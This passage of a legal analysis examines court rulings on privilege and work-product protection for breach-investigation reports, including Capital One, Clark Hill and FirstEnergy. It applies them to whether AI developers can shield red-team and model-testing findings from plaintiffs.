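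In *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2014), Chief Judge Haynes of the federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, protected Stroz's work on both grounds. He also applied the rule that shields experts who will not testify, and barred Visa from questioning the firm. Visa already had Trustwave's analysis. Haynes ordered Genesco to disclose the repairs it had made in response to that analysis, because they were ordinary business.

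Haynes extended attorney-client privilege to Stroz, quoting *Kovel* on how foreign accounting is to most lawyers. He did not ask whether Stroz was interpreting what Genesco had told its lawyers or discovering new facts about the intrusion, the distinction that decided *Ackert*. A developer can therefore cite *Genesco* to claim privilege over new test results, but its opponent can reply that Haynes never addressed the main objection.

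A later order in the same case may be closer to AI testing. Genesco had also hired a second firm to help it comply with the card industry's security standards. Orrick's *Court Says Cyber Forensics Covered by Legal Privilege* (2015) reports that in March 2015 the court again refused Visa's demands for investigative material. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Why Your Data Forensic Investigations Should Be Directed By Counsel* describes the protected work as a compliance security audit managed by lawyers. An audit of a hiring tool for compliance with antidiscrimination law would be much like that. However, both accounts come from law firms that recommend the arrangement, and the order is hard to reconcile with the 1992 decision that treated a consultant's waste-compliance plan as business advice.

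After these rulings, running a "dual-track" investigation soon became standard advice. National Law Review's *Target Discovery Ruling Sheds Light on Preserving Privilege of Post-Breach Internal Investigations* recommends that outside lawyers hire the forensic team, and warns that privilege might not attach if in-house lawyers do it. That may be prudent, but *Genesco* did not require it. In that case, an outside lawyer chose Stroz, but Sisson, the company's own lawyer, retained the firm.

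### Experian: one report and few readers

Experian, a credit reporting company, learned in September 2015 that an intruder had broken into one of its systems. It immediately retained the law firm Jones Day, which hired the security consultancy Mandiant to analyze the attack. Experian announced the breach on October 1. The first lawsuit was filed the next day, and more than forty others eventually followed. Mandiant finished its report by the end of October and gave it to Jones Day, which passed it to Experian's in-house lawyers.

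Guilford (2017) denied the plaintiffs' request for the report in *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation*. Experian had kept the report from the incident response team and the staff repairing the affected systems. The law firm Baker Donelson writes that the in-house lawyers discussed it with the board to plan the company's defense, but Guilford does not mention this discussion. Lawyers for T-Mobile, an Experian client, received a redacted copy.

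The plaintiffs' main argument was that Experian had to investigate anyway. They claimed it had hired Mandiant to do this ordinary work after realizing its own experts lacked the resources. Guilford accepted that the law and Experian's contract with T-Mobile both required it to investigate. But he applied the Ninth Circuit's version of the test for whether a document would have been made anyway. Under that version, litigation need not be the main motive, so a report can serve a business duty and still be work product.

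Guilford found that Experian met this test. Jones Day had instructed Mandiant, and Experian had supplied declarations about the purpose of the work. Experian had also not given the full report to its incident response team. He reasoned that it would have done so if the report had been more useful for the internal investigation or repairs than for the defense.

That inference is sensible but doesn't prove as much as Guilford needed. Keeping the report from the engineers shows that the lawyers wanted to control it, but not what Experian would have commissioned if nobody had been likely to sue. A company with a duty to investigate and too few experts of its own might have hired Mandiant for much the same analysis. Guilford concluded that the content would have been different but did not explain how. Other judges can weigh such facts differently. In 2020, Capital One lost its claim to work-product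 protection for another Mandiant report, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) describes.

The plaintiffs also tried to show substantial need. Their expert believed Mandiant must have examined live servers, which no one could later inspect in the same state. Experian presented evidence that Mandiant had worked only from server images. The plaintiffs could get the same images through discovery and pay an expert to analyze them, and Guilford held that the expense and inconvenience were not enough to overcome the protection.

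Sharing the redacted report with T-Mobile's lawyers did not waive the protection either. The two companies had signed a joint defense agreement just before Jones Day retained Mandiant, because both saw a risk of litigation. If a company runs its chatbot on another developer's model and both expect to be sued over the same harmful answer, their lawyers could probably exchange a specialist's findings under a similar agreement without losing work-product protection.

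Guilford left two questions open that matter to AI developers. Having found the report to be work product, he did not decide whether attorney-client privilege also covered it, so *Experian* does not help a developer that expects no lawsuit. He also declined to find that an earlier Mandiant report was privileged. According to the plaintiffs, Mandiant had done a very similar analysis of Experian's system in 2013, two years before the breach. That report is probably the closest thing in these cases to a red-team exercise before release, and a plaintiff would want either one as evidence that the company already knew of the weakness.

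### A second inquiry or a short list of readers

When the banks said that Target would have investigated anyway, Target could agree and point to the investigation the banks already had. Experian had an incident response team, but Guilford does not mention any separate forensic report that Experian gave the plaintiffs. Experian's claim rested on why Jones Day had commissioned the work and how few people had received the result.

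A company is in a weak position if it has neither a second investigation nor a consultant hired by its lawyers. The law firm Locke Lord (2017) describes how the health insurer Premera tried to rely on both decisions. Premera had hired Mandiant itself, and its outside lawyers later took over supervision without changing the scope of the work. The court held that the change of supervisor was not enough by itself to protect all the later work. An AI company whose testing vendor is already at work would face the same objection if it moved the contract to its law firm after a bad result without changing what the vendor does.

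Suppose a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose to a patient and the family is about to sue. If the company follows Target's approach, it pays for two inquiries that partly overlap, but its engineers get a usable account of the failure. Experian's approach costs less, but the people who must repair the chatbot don't get the full report, while other patients may still be asking it questions. A developer could copy Target's split in its testing contracts, but would have to do so voluntarily if no outside body like the card brands demanded an investigation.

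Either way, the company should preserve the version of the model that gave the answer, along with its settings and logs. Keyes and Guilford could both point to images that the plaintiffs' experts could study. If the company has replaced the model and kept no copy, the family can make the live-server argument that failed against Experian, and this time the facts would support it.

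## Capital One and Clark Hill: reports that had to be handed over

Experian did not have to hand over its Mandiant report in 2017 because the judge believed the lawyers had commissioned it for the lawsuits. Three years later, the bank Capital One made the same claim about a Mandiant report on its own breach. The bank's law firm had directed the work and received the report first. But Capital One had agreed to buy much the same investigation for its own use before anyone discovered the breach.

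### What Capital One had already bought

Capital One signed a master services agreement with Mandiant on November 30, 2015, according to Judge Trenga's opinion in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020). Such an agreement sets the general terms, and later statements of work specify the tasks. Judge Trenga writes that a key purpose of these contracts was to let the bank respond quickly to a security incident.

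The statement of work that mattered in court dates from January 7, 2019. It required Mandiant to provide 285 hours of services that year in return for a retainer, according to *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Mandiant also had to write a final report on its work and, if necessary, a technical document recommending repairs. Capital One paid the retainer in February and recorded it as a "business critical" expense rather than a legal one.

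On July 19, 2019, Capital One determined that an outsider had obtained personal information about its credit card customers and applicants. It retained the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. On July 24 the bank and the law firm signed a letter agreement with Mandiant, which differed very little from the contract Capital One already had:

| | Statement of work, January 2019 | Letter agreement, July 2019 |
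|---|---|---|
| Services | Incident response; analysis of forensic evidence, logs and malware; help with repairs | The same |
| Payment | Retainer paid by Capital One | On the same terms |
| Who directs Mandiant | Capital One | Debevoise |
| Who receives the results | Capital One | Debevoise |

An addendum two days later added penetration testing.

On July 29, Capital One announced the breach, which affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to a chronology by Stark (2020), a consultant who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission's internet enforcement office. The first lawsuit came the next day, and more than sixty followed. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise on September 4. Capital One paid for the work from the existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and did not reclassify the payments as legal expenses until December.

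The law firm Severson & Werson quotes at length from the first ruling, in which Magistrate Judge Anderson described who received the report. Debevoise gave it to Capital One's legal department and board of directors. Capital One listed as recipients about fifty employees, four federal regulators, the accounting firm Ernst & Young and a general email box whose users it did not identify. One employee got the report for a "2nd line business need". Capital One did not explain why each recipient needed the report, or what limits it had put on copying and discussing it.

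### The two-part test from RLI v. Conseco

Anderson ordered Capital One to produce the report on May 26, 2020, and Trenga affirmed the order on June 25. Both applied a test from *Rli Ins. Co. v. Conseco, Inc* (Payne, 2007), an insurance dispute in the same court. RLI had insured Conseco against the costs of shareholder lawsuits. Payne granted Conseco's request to make John Rasmussen answer questions he had declined to answer.

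Under the test, the company has to prove that litigation was a real likelihood, not merely a possibility, when it created the document. It also has to prove that the document would not have existed in essentially the same form without litigation. This second part is the would-have-been-made-anyway test, which Payne drew partly from *Adlman*.

Capital One easily passed the first part. Anderson had no doubt that the bank faced a very real prospect of substantial claims once it announced the breach, and nobody seems to have disputed this in front of Trenga.

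Capital One then argued that if a company already expects lawsuits when it commissions a document, it shouldn't matter whether the document would have existed anyway. Trenga noted that Capital One had earlier accepted both parts of the test, which might have been enough to bar the argument. He also thought the argument was wrong. In 1992, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit had told judges to look for the "driving force" behind a document, and had denied protection to whatever a company produces in the ordinary course of business. On Capital One's reading, nearly everything a company commissioned after a serious accident would become work product.

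The second part depended on the two contracts. Both required Mandiant to provide the same services, and the letter agreement kept the older terms except where it contradicted them. Trenga found it unreasonable to think that Mandiant would have withheld this "business critical" information from Capital One if Debevoise had not been involved.

Capital One replied that Mandiant would have concentrated on repairs if it had been working for the business, but that Debevoise had it look into causes that bore on legal liability. The distinction is sensible in principle, but the January contract already required Mandiant to investigate the facts on which cause and liability depend. Capital One also had too little evidence of how a report for the business would have differed. Written instructions from Debevoise giving Mandiant work beyond its usual tasks would probably have helped.

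Capital One's chief information security officer and a manager from its cyber incident team had also led an internal investigation alongside Mandiant's. This seems similar to Target's arrangement, but Capital One gave Anderson only a brief summary of its internal inquiries and did not say which records it would hand over. Trenga called the internal report relatively short and somewhat conclusory, and saw nothing to suggest that it resembled what Mandiant would have written for the business. A second inquiry therefore helps only if the company can show that it covered what the business itself needed to know.

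Capital One's last objection was that Anderson had denied the report protection because of who received it afterwards. Trenga answered that Anderson had used the later distribution as evidence of why Capital One had wanted the report. Regulators and the auditor had received it, and staff had planned to use it for financial disclosures required by law. These uses suggest that the bank would have needed the report even if nobody had sued.

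Neither judge decided whether sharing the report had waived protection, or whether the plaintiffs needed the report badly enough to overcome it. Anderson wrote in a footnote, which Stark quotes, that the waiver argument might have some merit, but he doubted the plaintiffs' need because the event logs and network diagrams that Mandiant had reviewed might be available to them. If Capital One had passed the second part of the test, the plaintiffs might well have had to do without the report.

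The order was also limited to work-product protection, because that was the only question before Trenga. According to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*, Anderson ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's final report but refused the plaintiffs' request for "related" materials.

An AI developer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it has a yearly contract with a red-teaming company, which tests each new model and investigates any serious failure after release. If the developer's chatbot then told a patient to take a dangerous dose, the developer would pass the first part of the test but probably fail the second, because the contract already requires the company to reproduce harmful answers, explain them and recommend fixes. A new letter from a law firm requesting the same work would not change that.

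### Why the PwC report stayed protected

Two months later the plaintiffs asked for a second report on the same breach, in which the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) analyzed both technical and non-technical causes. Anderson denied the request in a ruling from the bench on August 21, 2020. Kohne's *Protecting Privilege*, a note from the law firm Akin Gump, gives the fullest account, and Law360's *Capital One Need Not Turn Over PwC Data Breach Report* confirms the outcome.

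Anderson gave particular weight to timing. Capital One's board and general counsel hired PwC after at least sixty lawsuits had begun. They asked the firm to advise the board on its fiduciary duties (its legal duties to the company and shareholders) and to give the legal department an independent expert opinion for the lawsuits and expected regulatory actions. PwC had worked for Capital One before, but never under a contract to find the root cause of a breach.

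The plaintiffs pointed out that more than 150 employees had seen the PwC report, about three times the number Anderson had counted for Mandiant's. It had also gone to regulators and the auditor. But this time Capital One could explain who had needed the report and why. Most recipients could not print or share it. Regulators received it only where the law required, and the auditor could read the report but not keep a copy. So the number of readers seems to have mattered less than the bank's ability to account for them.

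Kohne concludes that such disputes may turn on "the thinnest of margins". The contracts explain more of the difference between the rulings than that suggests, since Capital One ordered Mandiant's investigation before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit and PwC's only after dozens had been filed. Still, the rulings are not fully consistent. The PwC report went to technology and cybersecurity staff who took part in repairs, among others, and in May Anderson had counted that kind of circulation against the bank. It may have helped that Capital One was by then under orders to give the plaintiffs Mandiant's account of the breach, although Kohne does not list this among Anderson's reasons. She also calls the PwC report privileged but does not say clearly which of the two protections he applied.

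For an AI developer, the PwC ruling is the more useful of the two because it describes an arrangement the developer could copy. After a lawsuit has begun, the general counsel could hire a specialist, with no standing contract, to investigate failures and ask whether the board met its legal duties when it approved the chatbot's release. The specialist may have to repeat some of the engineers' tests, but the product team would not have asked about the board's legal duties. Kohne, like many law firms, advises having outside lawyers do the hiring. Yet Capital One had to hand over the report that Debevoise directed and could withhold the one ordered by its own board and general counsel.

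### Premera and Dominion Dental: the same work under a law firm

Anderson and Trenga both relied on Simon (2017), an order in *Colcord v. Premera Blue Cross*, litigation that lawyers usually call *In re Premera*. Mandiant had discovered malware while reviewing the health insurer's data systems. An amended statement of work then put Premera's outside lawyers in charge of Mandiant's work, but Simon found that the only change was in "the identity of its direct supervisor".

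Simon required Premera to show that the lawyers had given Mandiant a different task or purpose, but it could not. Premera had to find and fix the weakness to prevent another attack, whether or not anybody sued. Simon granted only part of the plaintiffs' request, but he ordered Premera to produce many kinds of documents, including draft press releases and customer notices as well as Mandiant's investigative records, according to Patterson Belknap's *A Question of Privilege* (2017), another law-firm note.

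Capital One tried to distinguish its case from Premera by pointing out that Mandiant had done no work on the breach until Debevoise was involved. Trenga accepted that but rejected the distinction, because Mandiant already had a contract to do the work.

Including lawyers in the contract from the beginning does not always protect a report from disclosure. Almost a year before it discovered its breach, the insurer Dominion Dental signed an agreement with its outside lawyers and Mandiant under which Mandiant would work alongside the lawyers. Dominion also submitted a sworn statement that the report would have been different without the threat of litigation. The federal court in eastern Virginia still ordered disclosure in 2019, noting that the descriptions of Mandiant's services before and after the breach were almost identical.

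*Dominion Dental* weakens the privilege claim of an AI developer that plans to send all its red-teaming through a law firm as a matter of routine. The developer's records would document the lawyers' role long before any dispute, but they would also show that the work was routine.

### Clark Hill: one firm in place of another

Clark Hill, a law firm, seemed to have avoided Capital One's mistake. After a cyberattack began on September 12, 2017, its outside lawyers hired Duff & Phelps, a different company from the firm's usual security vendor, eSentire. The attack led to the public release of confidential information about a former client, Guo Wengui, who sued. Clark Hill gave him eSentire's documents but withheld Duff & Phelps's. It cited *Target* and described two tracks, with eSentire working to keep the business running and Duff & Phelps working for the lawyers.

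Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, read the Duff & Phelps report privately and ordered Clark Hill to hand it over. He started from the view that a law firm holding sensitive material has to find out how an intruder got in, whether or not it expects a lawsuit. Clark Hill did not really dispute this, so its case depended on showing that eSentire had done the ordinary investigation, and the record did not support that.

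No sworn statement said that eSentire had investigated how the breach happened. Eric Rouseau, the director of information security, came closest. He said that because of eSentire's work the firm had not needed the Duff & Phelps report "for business continuity", but a vendor can get a network running again without learning how the intruder got in. Boasberg called Rouseau's statement equivocal.

Clark Hill's answers to Guo's interrogatories, which are written questions that a party must answer under oath, did more damage. Guo asked what the firm knew about the causes of the attack. Clark Hill refused to say, on the ground that its understanding came solely from its outside lawyers and the consultants they had retained. That answer was meant to keep the information privileged, but if eSentire had investigated separately, Clark Hill would have had its own understanding of the causes.

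The dates also suggested that one company had replaced the other. On September 13 eSentire sent a timeline of the attack, which it described as not necessarily complete, and warned that the network might be compromised. Clark Hill could not point to any investigative or repair work by eSentire after September 14. At 1:30 p.m. on September 14 Rouseau asked Duff & Phelps for help, and its team arrived at 11:45 p.m. and began investigating. By the next morning its staff were being called "the incident response team" in emails. The engagement letters, also dated September 14, said that Duff & Phelps was there solely to help the lawyers give legal advice.

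The report then went to some of the firm's leaders and IT staff as well as its lawyers, and to the FBI for its own investigation. Clark Hill's general counsel, Edward Hood, swore that the firm had used it to manage "any issues, including" possible litigation, and Boasberg emphasized the word "including". Boasberg accepted Guo's explanation that the report circulated widely because Clark Hill had recorded the facts of the attack nowhere else.

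An AI company could make the same mistake in its interrogatory answers. Suppose a plaintiff asks why a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, and the company replies that it knows only what its lawyers' specialist found. The company may protect that one answer, but it has also admitted that its engineers never worked out the cause. It would then struggle to persuade a judge that the specialist's report came from a second, purely legal inquiry. If the engineers did investigate, the company should be able to answer from their work.

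Clark Hill also claimed attorney-client privilege, which would have protected the report even if the firm had needed it for business. A report from a consultant to a lawyer is not a communication between lawyer and client, so the claim depended on *Kovel*. Boasberg held that courts must apply that decision narrowly, because an opponent cannot overcome the privilege by showing need. He concluded that Clark Hill had wanted cybersecurity expertise from Duff & Phelps rather than legal advice from its lawyers. The report contained pages of specific recommendations for tightening the firm's security, and the firm's IT staff had received it.

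This is the last of Friendly's conditions. Clark Hill failed it, so Boasberg did not have to address the question that decided *Ackert*. A developer could weaken Boasberg's objection by having its specialist leave recommendations out of the report, but the findings might still be new information.

*Target* was the only decision Clark Hill cited in which a court had applied the privilege to a similar forensic report. Boasberg was not sure it was correct, and he found the facts different. Target had actually conducted an ordinary investigation, its lawyers' inquiry had not focused on repairs, and he saw no sign that Target had shared the lawyers' material as widely as Clark Hill had. He seems to have overstated what *Target* protected, since he wrote of a protected report and Keyes had ruled only on emails. *Genesco*, where the judge extended the privilege to a forensic firm's work, would have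 been a better precedent for Clark Hill.

Boasberg also ordered Clark Hill to answer the questions about what it knew. The order helps settle whether a company must disclose facts it learned only through its lawyers' specialist, which *Upjohn* left unclear. But he had already decided that neither protection covered the specialist's work, so a company with a valid claim to privilege could still argue that it need not answer. He did not decide whether giving the report to the FBI had waived the privilege, so the ruling leaves open whether a developer would waive it by sharing a specialist's findings with the police or a regulator.

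### McMenamins: the same result in Washington State

In *Leonard v. McMenamins*, decided in Seattle's federal court district in December 2023, current and former employees sued McMenamins, a hotel and pub company, after criminals stole employees' personal data in a ransomware attack. McMenamins had hired the law firm Stoel Rives, which engaged Stroz Friedberg for consulting, technical and investigative services (McDonald Hopkins, *Leonard v. McMenamins*). The law firm said it needed that help to advise its client, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Any Data Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection Part I* (2024). The court found that Stroz Friedberg's report served business purposes, and rejected both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection.

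McMenamins argued that its case was like *Target* and *Experian*. McGuireWoods explains that the court distinguished *Experian* because Experian's incident response team had not received the report, whereas Stroz Friedberg had taken part in many of McMenamins' internal business discussions. McGuireWoods' *Can Any Data Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection Part III* (2024) adds that the court thought the facts were closer to those of an earlier case that the company had lost.

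A judge had protected Stroz Friedberg's work for Genesco's lawyers nine years earlier, so the consultant's identity does not decide whether a report is protected. The appeals circuit doesn't decide it either, since *Premera*, *Experian* and *McMenamins* all come from trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, and only Experian was able to withhold its report. McGuireWoods thinks courts have rejected all but a few of these claims.

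The remark about business discussions is a particular problem for AI safety work. A specialist who finds a serious flaw will want to talk to the engineers, and may join the meetings where managers decide whether to restrict the chatbot or take it offline. Those conversations could prevent further harm, but they would also give a plaintiff evidence that the specialist was working for the business.

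### Do these rulings punish preparation?

Capital One told Trenga that Anderson's order was unworkable, especially for heavily regulated companies. It argued that a bank would have to either keep no incident response firm on retainer or bring in an unfamiliar one whenever it expected a lawsuit. Sullivan & Cromwell also report the objection that a company must give up either legal protection or a consultant who already knows its network. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020) adds that the ruling discourages advance planning, which regulators encourage.

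The order affected only whether Capital One could keep Mandiant's report from the people suing it. Stark compares it to telling a heart attack patient to avoid their longtime cardiologist, but the bank could still use Mandiant. A better objection is that the order gives a company that wants to keep such a report secret a reason to choose a less suitable investigator, at a time when mistakes are damaging.

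Trenga answered in a footnote that companies could protect their work by using different vendors, scopes of work or investigation teams. He quoted an executive at a cybersecurity analytics company, who recommended separate statements of work for breach investigations and said these should "look and feel different" from a vendor's usual services. On this view, Capital One could have kept Mandiant for both jobs if the work for its lawyers had really been different.

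That is a fair answer to the claim that companies have to choose between two bad options, but it makes the alternatives sound easier than they are. Clark Hill used a different vendor and still lost, because that vendor did the work the business needed. A separate statement of work would fail for the same reason if it only reworded the usual investigation. To get protection, a company generally has to pay for an ordinary investigation as well and let its opponents see the results of that one.

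Bringing in a different specialist may be harder in AI safety work. A specialist who has tested several versions of a model knows where it tends to fail and which fixes have been tried, and a newcomer could need weeks to learn this. Under Trenga's approach, the developer could keep that specialist on the engineering side, accept that a plaintiff may read the resulting report, and give the lawyers' narrower questions to someone else. It could also ask the same specialist to do both jobs under separate contracts, but it would then need records that could show a judge which findings came from which job.

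## FirstEnergy: an appeals court protects an investigation with business uses

Trial judges decided *Capital One*, *Clark Hill* and the other disputes over breach reports, and several counted a report's business uses against the company. In October 2025 a federal appeals court rejected similar reasoning in *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (Sixth Circuit, 2025). That case arose from a bribery scandal, and the investigators were law firms rather than technical consultants. An AI developer that cites the ruling will have to explain why that difference shouldn't matter.

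### The scandal and the order to produce everything

In late 2016 FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric utility, was in financial trouble because of two failing nuclear plants that a subsidiary owned. FirstEnergy allegedly gave millions of dollars to the campaign funds of Larry Householder, a state legislator who later became Speaker of the Ohio House. Householder pushed through House Bill 6, under which electricity customers would pay for a $1.3 billion bailout of the company and a further $100 million a year.

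In July 2020 federal prosecutors released a criminal complaint against Householder and sent subpoenas to FirstEnergy. The company's stock fell 45% the next day. Within a week FirstEnergy had hired the law firm Jones Day to investigate the allegations and advise it on the subpoenas. An independent committee of its board hired another firm, Squire Patton Boggs, to investigate too. Within weeks three state and federal regulators had opened inquiries, and the company and some of its directors and officers faced eight civil lawsuits.

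Shareholders in one of those suits demanded every document about the two investigations that FirstEnergy had withheld. They also wanted its witnesses to answer all questions about the investigations. The trial judge, Algenon Marbley, ordered FirstEnergy to produce the documents. He noted that the company had used the results to make business decisions, and concluded that it had wanted business advice all along.

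FirstEnergy couldn't easily appeal, because a party normally has to wait for the final judgment, and by then its opponents would have read the files. So it asked the Sixth Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court while the case continues. Appeals courts seldom grant one in a privilege dispute, because the party asking has to show that the lower court clearly erred and that there is no other adequate way to fix the error. Thirty-nine law firms filed a brief supporting FirstEnergy. A Reuters column, *Appeals court halts ‘shockwave’ attorney-client privilege ruling*, pointed out that investigations like FirstEnergy's are lucrative work for law firms.

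The Sixth Circuit suspended Marbley's order in August 2025, threw it out on October 3, and refused to reconsider in November. Mealey's, in *6th Circuit Won’t Rehear Decision Vacating Deposition Order Against FirstEnergy* (2025), reports that the court also agreed with FirstEnergy that its ruling covered testimony about the investigations as well as documents. No judge asked for a rehearing by the full court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025).

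### Legal advice that a company uses for business

The three judges thought the case was much like *Upjohn*. FirstEnergy and its board had asked lawyers what had happened, whether it was illegal and what to do about it. One director swore that Squire's lawyers often met with the directors to discuss their findings and the company's possible criminal and civil liability.

The appeals judges thought Marbley was wrong to decide the question by looking at what FirstEnergy did with the advice. The privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, and companies seek it all the time to make business decisions. The judges gave pay plans, company sales, possible bankruptcies and dismissals as examples. They added that nearly all companies facing accusations this serious would have a business reason for wanting a lawyer's opinion.

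In all of these examples the company wanted legal advice, but for a business reason. *FirstEnergy* would also help an employer that asked its lawyers whether a hiring tool breaks antidiscrimination law and then stopped using the tool because of the answer, but it wouldn't help an employer that only wanted to know how accurately the tool ranks résumés.

The shareholders also argued that the law firms had only reported facts. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the privilege does not cover facts a lawyer learns from other people and merely passes on to the client. But the judges wrote that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts", and Jones Day and Squire had worked out what happened, whether it was lawful and what liability could follow.

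The same goes for a red-team file. A law firm that only forwards the specialist's log of the model's harmful answers is passing on facts, but the facts in its memo on liability are part of its legal advice.

### How large must the legal purpose be?

Federal courts agree that a communication can be privileged even if it also has a business purpose, but they disagree about how important the legal purpose has to be.

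The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit set the more generous standard in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014). A whistleblower had accused the military contractor of inflating costs and taking kickbacks in Iraq. The company had already investigated the alleged misconduct under its code of business conduct. The trial judge ordered it to hand over the records, reasoning that government contracting rules required such investigations, so the company would have done them even if it had not wanted legal advice.

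The appeals court disagreed. It thought finding a single main purpose could be impossible when legal and business motives overlap, so it asked whether obtaining or giving legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the internal investigation. Non-lawyers had done many of the interviews, but the court didn't count this against the privilege claim because they were acting for the company's legal department.

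The Ninth Circuit kept the primary-purpose test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021), which concerned a law firm that had advised a client on taxes and prepared tax returns. The company and the firm wanted the court to apply the looser "because of" test from work-product law. The court refused, partly because companies might then involve lawyers in ordinary business decisions to hide those decisions from future opponents. It left open whether legal advice need only be *a* primary purpose, as in *Kellogg*, rather than *the* primary purpose, and thought this would matter only in very close cases. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in January 2023 without resolving the disagreement.

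The two approaches could lead to different results for a test of a hiring tool. The company that sells the tool needs to choose between two versions before a spring release. Its outside lawyers need to know whether either version scores Black applicants lower so they can advise on discrimination claims. The law firm retains a specialist, who submits thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Emails show that the product managers pushed for the test because of the release date, but also that the lawyers relied on it in a detailed opinion.

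In a federal court in Washington, D.C., the company could argue that legal advice was one of the significant purposes of its exchanges with the law firm about the test, and it would probably succeed if the judge applied *Kellogg* to a product test. In California, a federal judge applying *Grand Jury* could read the same exchanges, decide that their main purpose was choosing between versions, and order the company to produce them. If the two purposes seemed equally important, the result would depend on the question the Ninth Circuit left open.

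The specialist's own report would still have to qualify under *Kovel*, because a generous view of mixed purposes does not make a technical expert part of the lawyer's team. Clark Hill had to hand over its consultant's report even though *Kellogg*, which takes that generous view, was binding on Boasberg.

The judges in *FirstEnergy* didn't clearly take either side. They wrote that the company had "primarily" sought legal advice, so it would have won under the stricter test as well. They cited *Kellogg*, but only on the harm that disclosure causes.

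Commentators nonetheless disagree about what the case requires. Parker Poe's *Sixth Circuit Sets Clear Standards for Privilege* (2025) tells companies that getting legal advice must still be the primary purpose of an investigation. Law360's *Utilizing 6th Circ.'s Expanded Internal Investigation Protection* (2025), published before the October opinion, claims that a company need only show that it went to a lawyer, whether its purpose was legal or business. A sentence in the August order, quoted by National Law Review, invites this reading by saying that what matters is "simply whether a company seeks legal advice". But even that sentence requires the company to have wanted legal advice, and the word "primarily" in the later opinion makes Law360's version hard to defend.

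### Work product and what the shareholders conceded

The Sixth Circuit held that work-product protection covered the investigations too. Its test is whether a company created a document because it reasonably expected litigation, rather than for ordinary business purposes. Marbley had found that concerns about employees and the business prompted the investigations. The appeals judges disagreed because FirstEnergy hired its lawyers only after the criminal complaint and the subpoenas, and many lawsuits followed within weeks.

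The shareholders had also told Marbley that "obviously" FirstEnergy would not have investigated but for the Justice Department's inquiry. This conceded the point on which Capital One lost protection for its Mandiant report.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer is unlikely to make a similar concession, because a developer whose chatbot has given a dangerous answer needs to find out why, even if no one sues.

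FirstEnergy also needed less paperwork than a developer should expect to need. Marbley had refused to consider a director's sworn declaration about why the investigations began, because it left out the words "as true". The Sixth Circuit called this a modest mistake and said the company would have won without the declaration, since the reason it had sought legal advice was obvious from the events. The purpose of a pre-release red-team exercise would be harder to infer, so a judge would probably want a sworn explanation from the people who ordered it.

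FirstEnergy also had not listed the withheld documents one by one. The two sides had agreed at the outset that neither needed to log privileged exchanges with its outside lawyers about the scandal if they took place after the date of the complaint. A developer without such an agreement would have to describe what it was withholding.

### Showing documents to the auditor

FirstEnergy had given thousands of documents to its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The shareholders argued that this waived both protections. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, giving different reasons for each protection.

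The judges found that FirstEnergy didn't waive attorney-client privilege by giving its auditor, PwC, documents that were never privileged. PwC's memos recorded that FirstEnergy had withheld the privileged ones. The judges didn't exempt auditors from the rule that a company loses the privilege by revealing a privileged communication to an outsider.

Work-product protection is harder to lose because only disclosure to an adversary waives it. Its purpose is to let each side prepare its case without the other seeing that work. Professional rules forbid PwC to reveal a client's confidential information without consent. The judges added that an independent auditor would have to withdraw once litigation with its client was imminent, so they did not see how PwC could be FirstEnergy's adversary. Anything PwC had received would, "at a minimum", keep its protection as work product.

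A developer that commissions tests before release should be careful about relying on this part of the ruling. If it expects no lawsuit, the specialist's report has no work-product protection, and showing the report to an auditor could waive the attorney-client privilege. The court's reasoning also relies on rules that bind accountants. The AI auditors that companies now hire to examine their models have no equivalent code that every court would recognize, so the developer would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Even without a waiver, giving an auditor a copy can make the report look like a business document, as it did in *Capital One*.

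Sharing findings with business partners is riskier. *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (The Legal Intelligencer, 2026) describes a 2023 ruling by a federal court in New Jersey in litigation over a breach at the American Medical Collection Agency. The court held that sharing a short version of a forensic analysis with outside parties that might themselves sue waived work-product protection for the full report, because the short version disclosed the investigation's goals, scope, methods and findings. A hospital that offers patients a developer's chatbot is likely to read the red-team results, but it might also sue the developer if a patient is harmed.

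FirstEnergy had also revealed some of its lawyers' findings, both in a deal with prosecutors to defer criminal charges and in civil litigation. The Sixth Circuit held that this did not waive privilege, because most of the information was never privileged and the rest tended to be bare conclusions rather than the substance of the lawyers' advice. A developer could therefore argue that it may announce a review's conclusion and keep the analysis privileged. But a reader who learns only that a hiring tool passed has little reason to trust the result, and the details that would make it convincing, such as how the specialist tested the tool, are similar to those that caused the waiver in New Jersey.

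### Does it help a technical specialist?

Because Jones Day and Squire were FirstEnergy's lawyers, the company never had to show that a consultant belonged to its legal team. The opinion does not mention *Kovel*. A developer claiming attorney-client privilege for a specialist's findings would still have to satisfy the limits in *Kovel* and *Ackert* before the Sixth Circuit's view of business uses helped it much.

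Some lawyers who advise on data breaches are more optimistic. National Law Review's *Court Decision Provides Guidance on Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), written by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, claims that the guidance "translates directly" to breach investigations. It also recommends hiring outside lawyers before any incident, so that penetration tests and vulnerability assessments are legally protected from the start. These are the closest equivalents to a pre-release red-team exercise, but the ruling offers little support for protecting them, because the judges relied heavily on the timing of FirstEnergy's decision to hire lawyers, which was a response to a criminal case.

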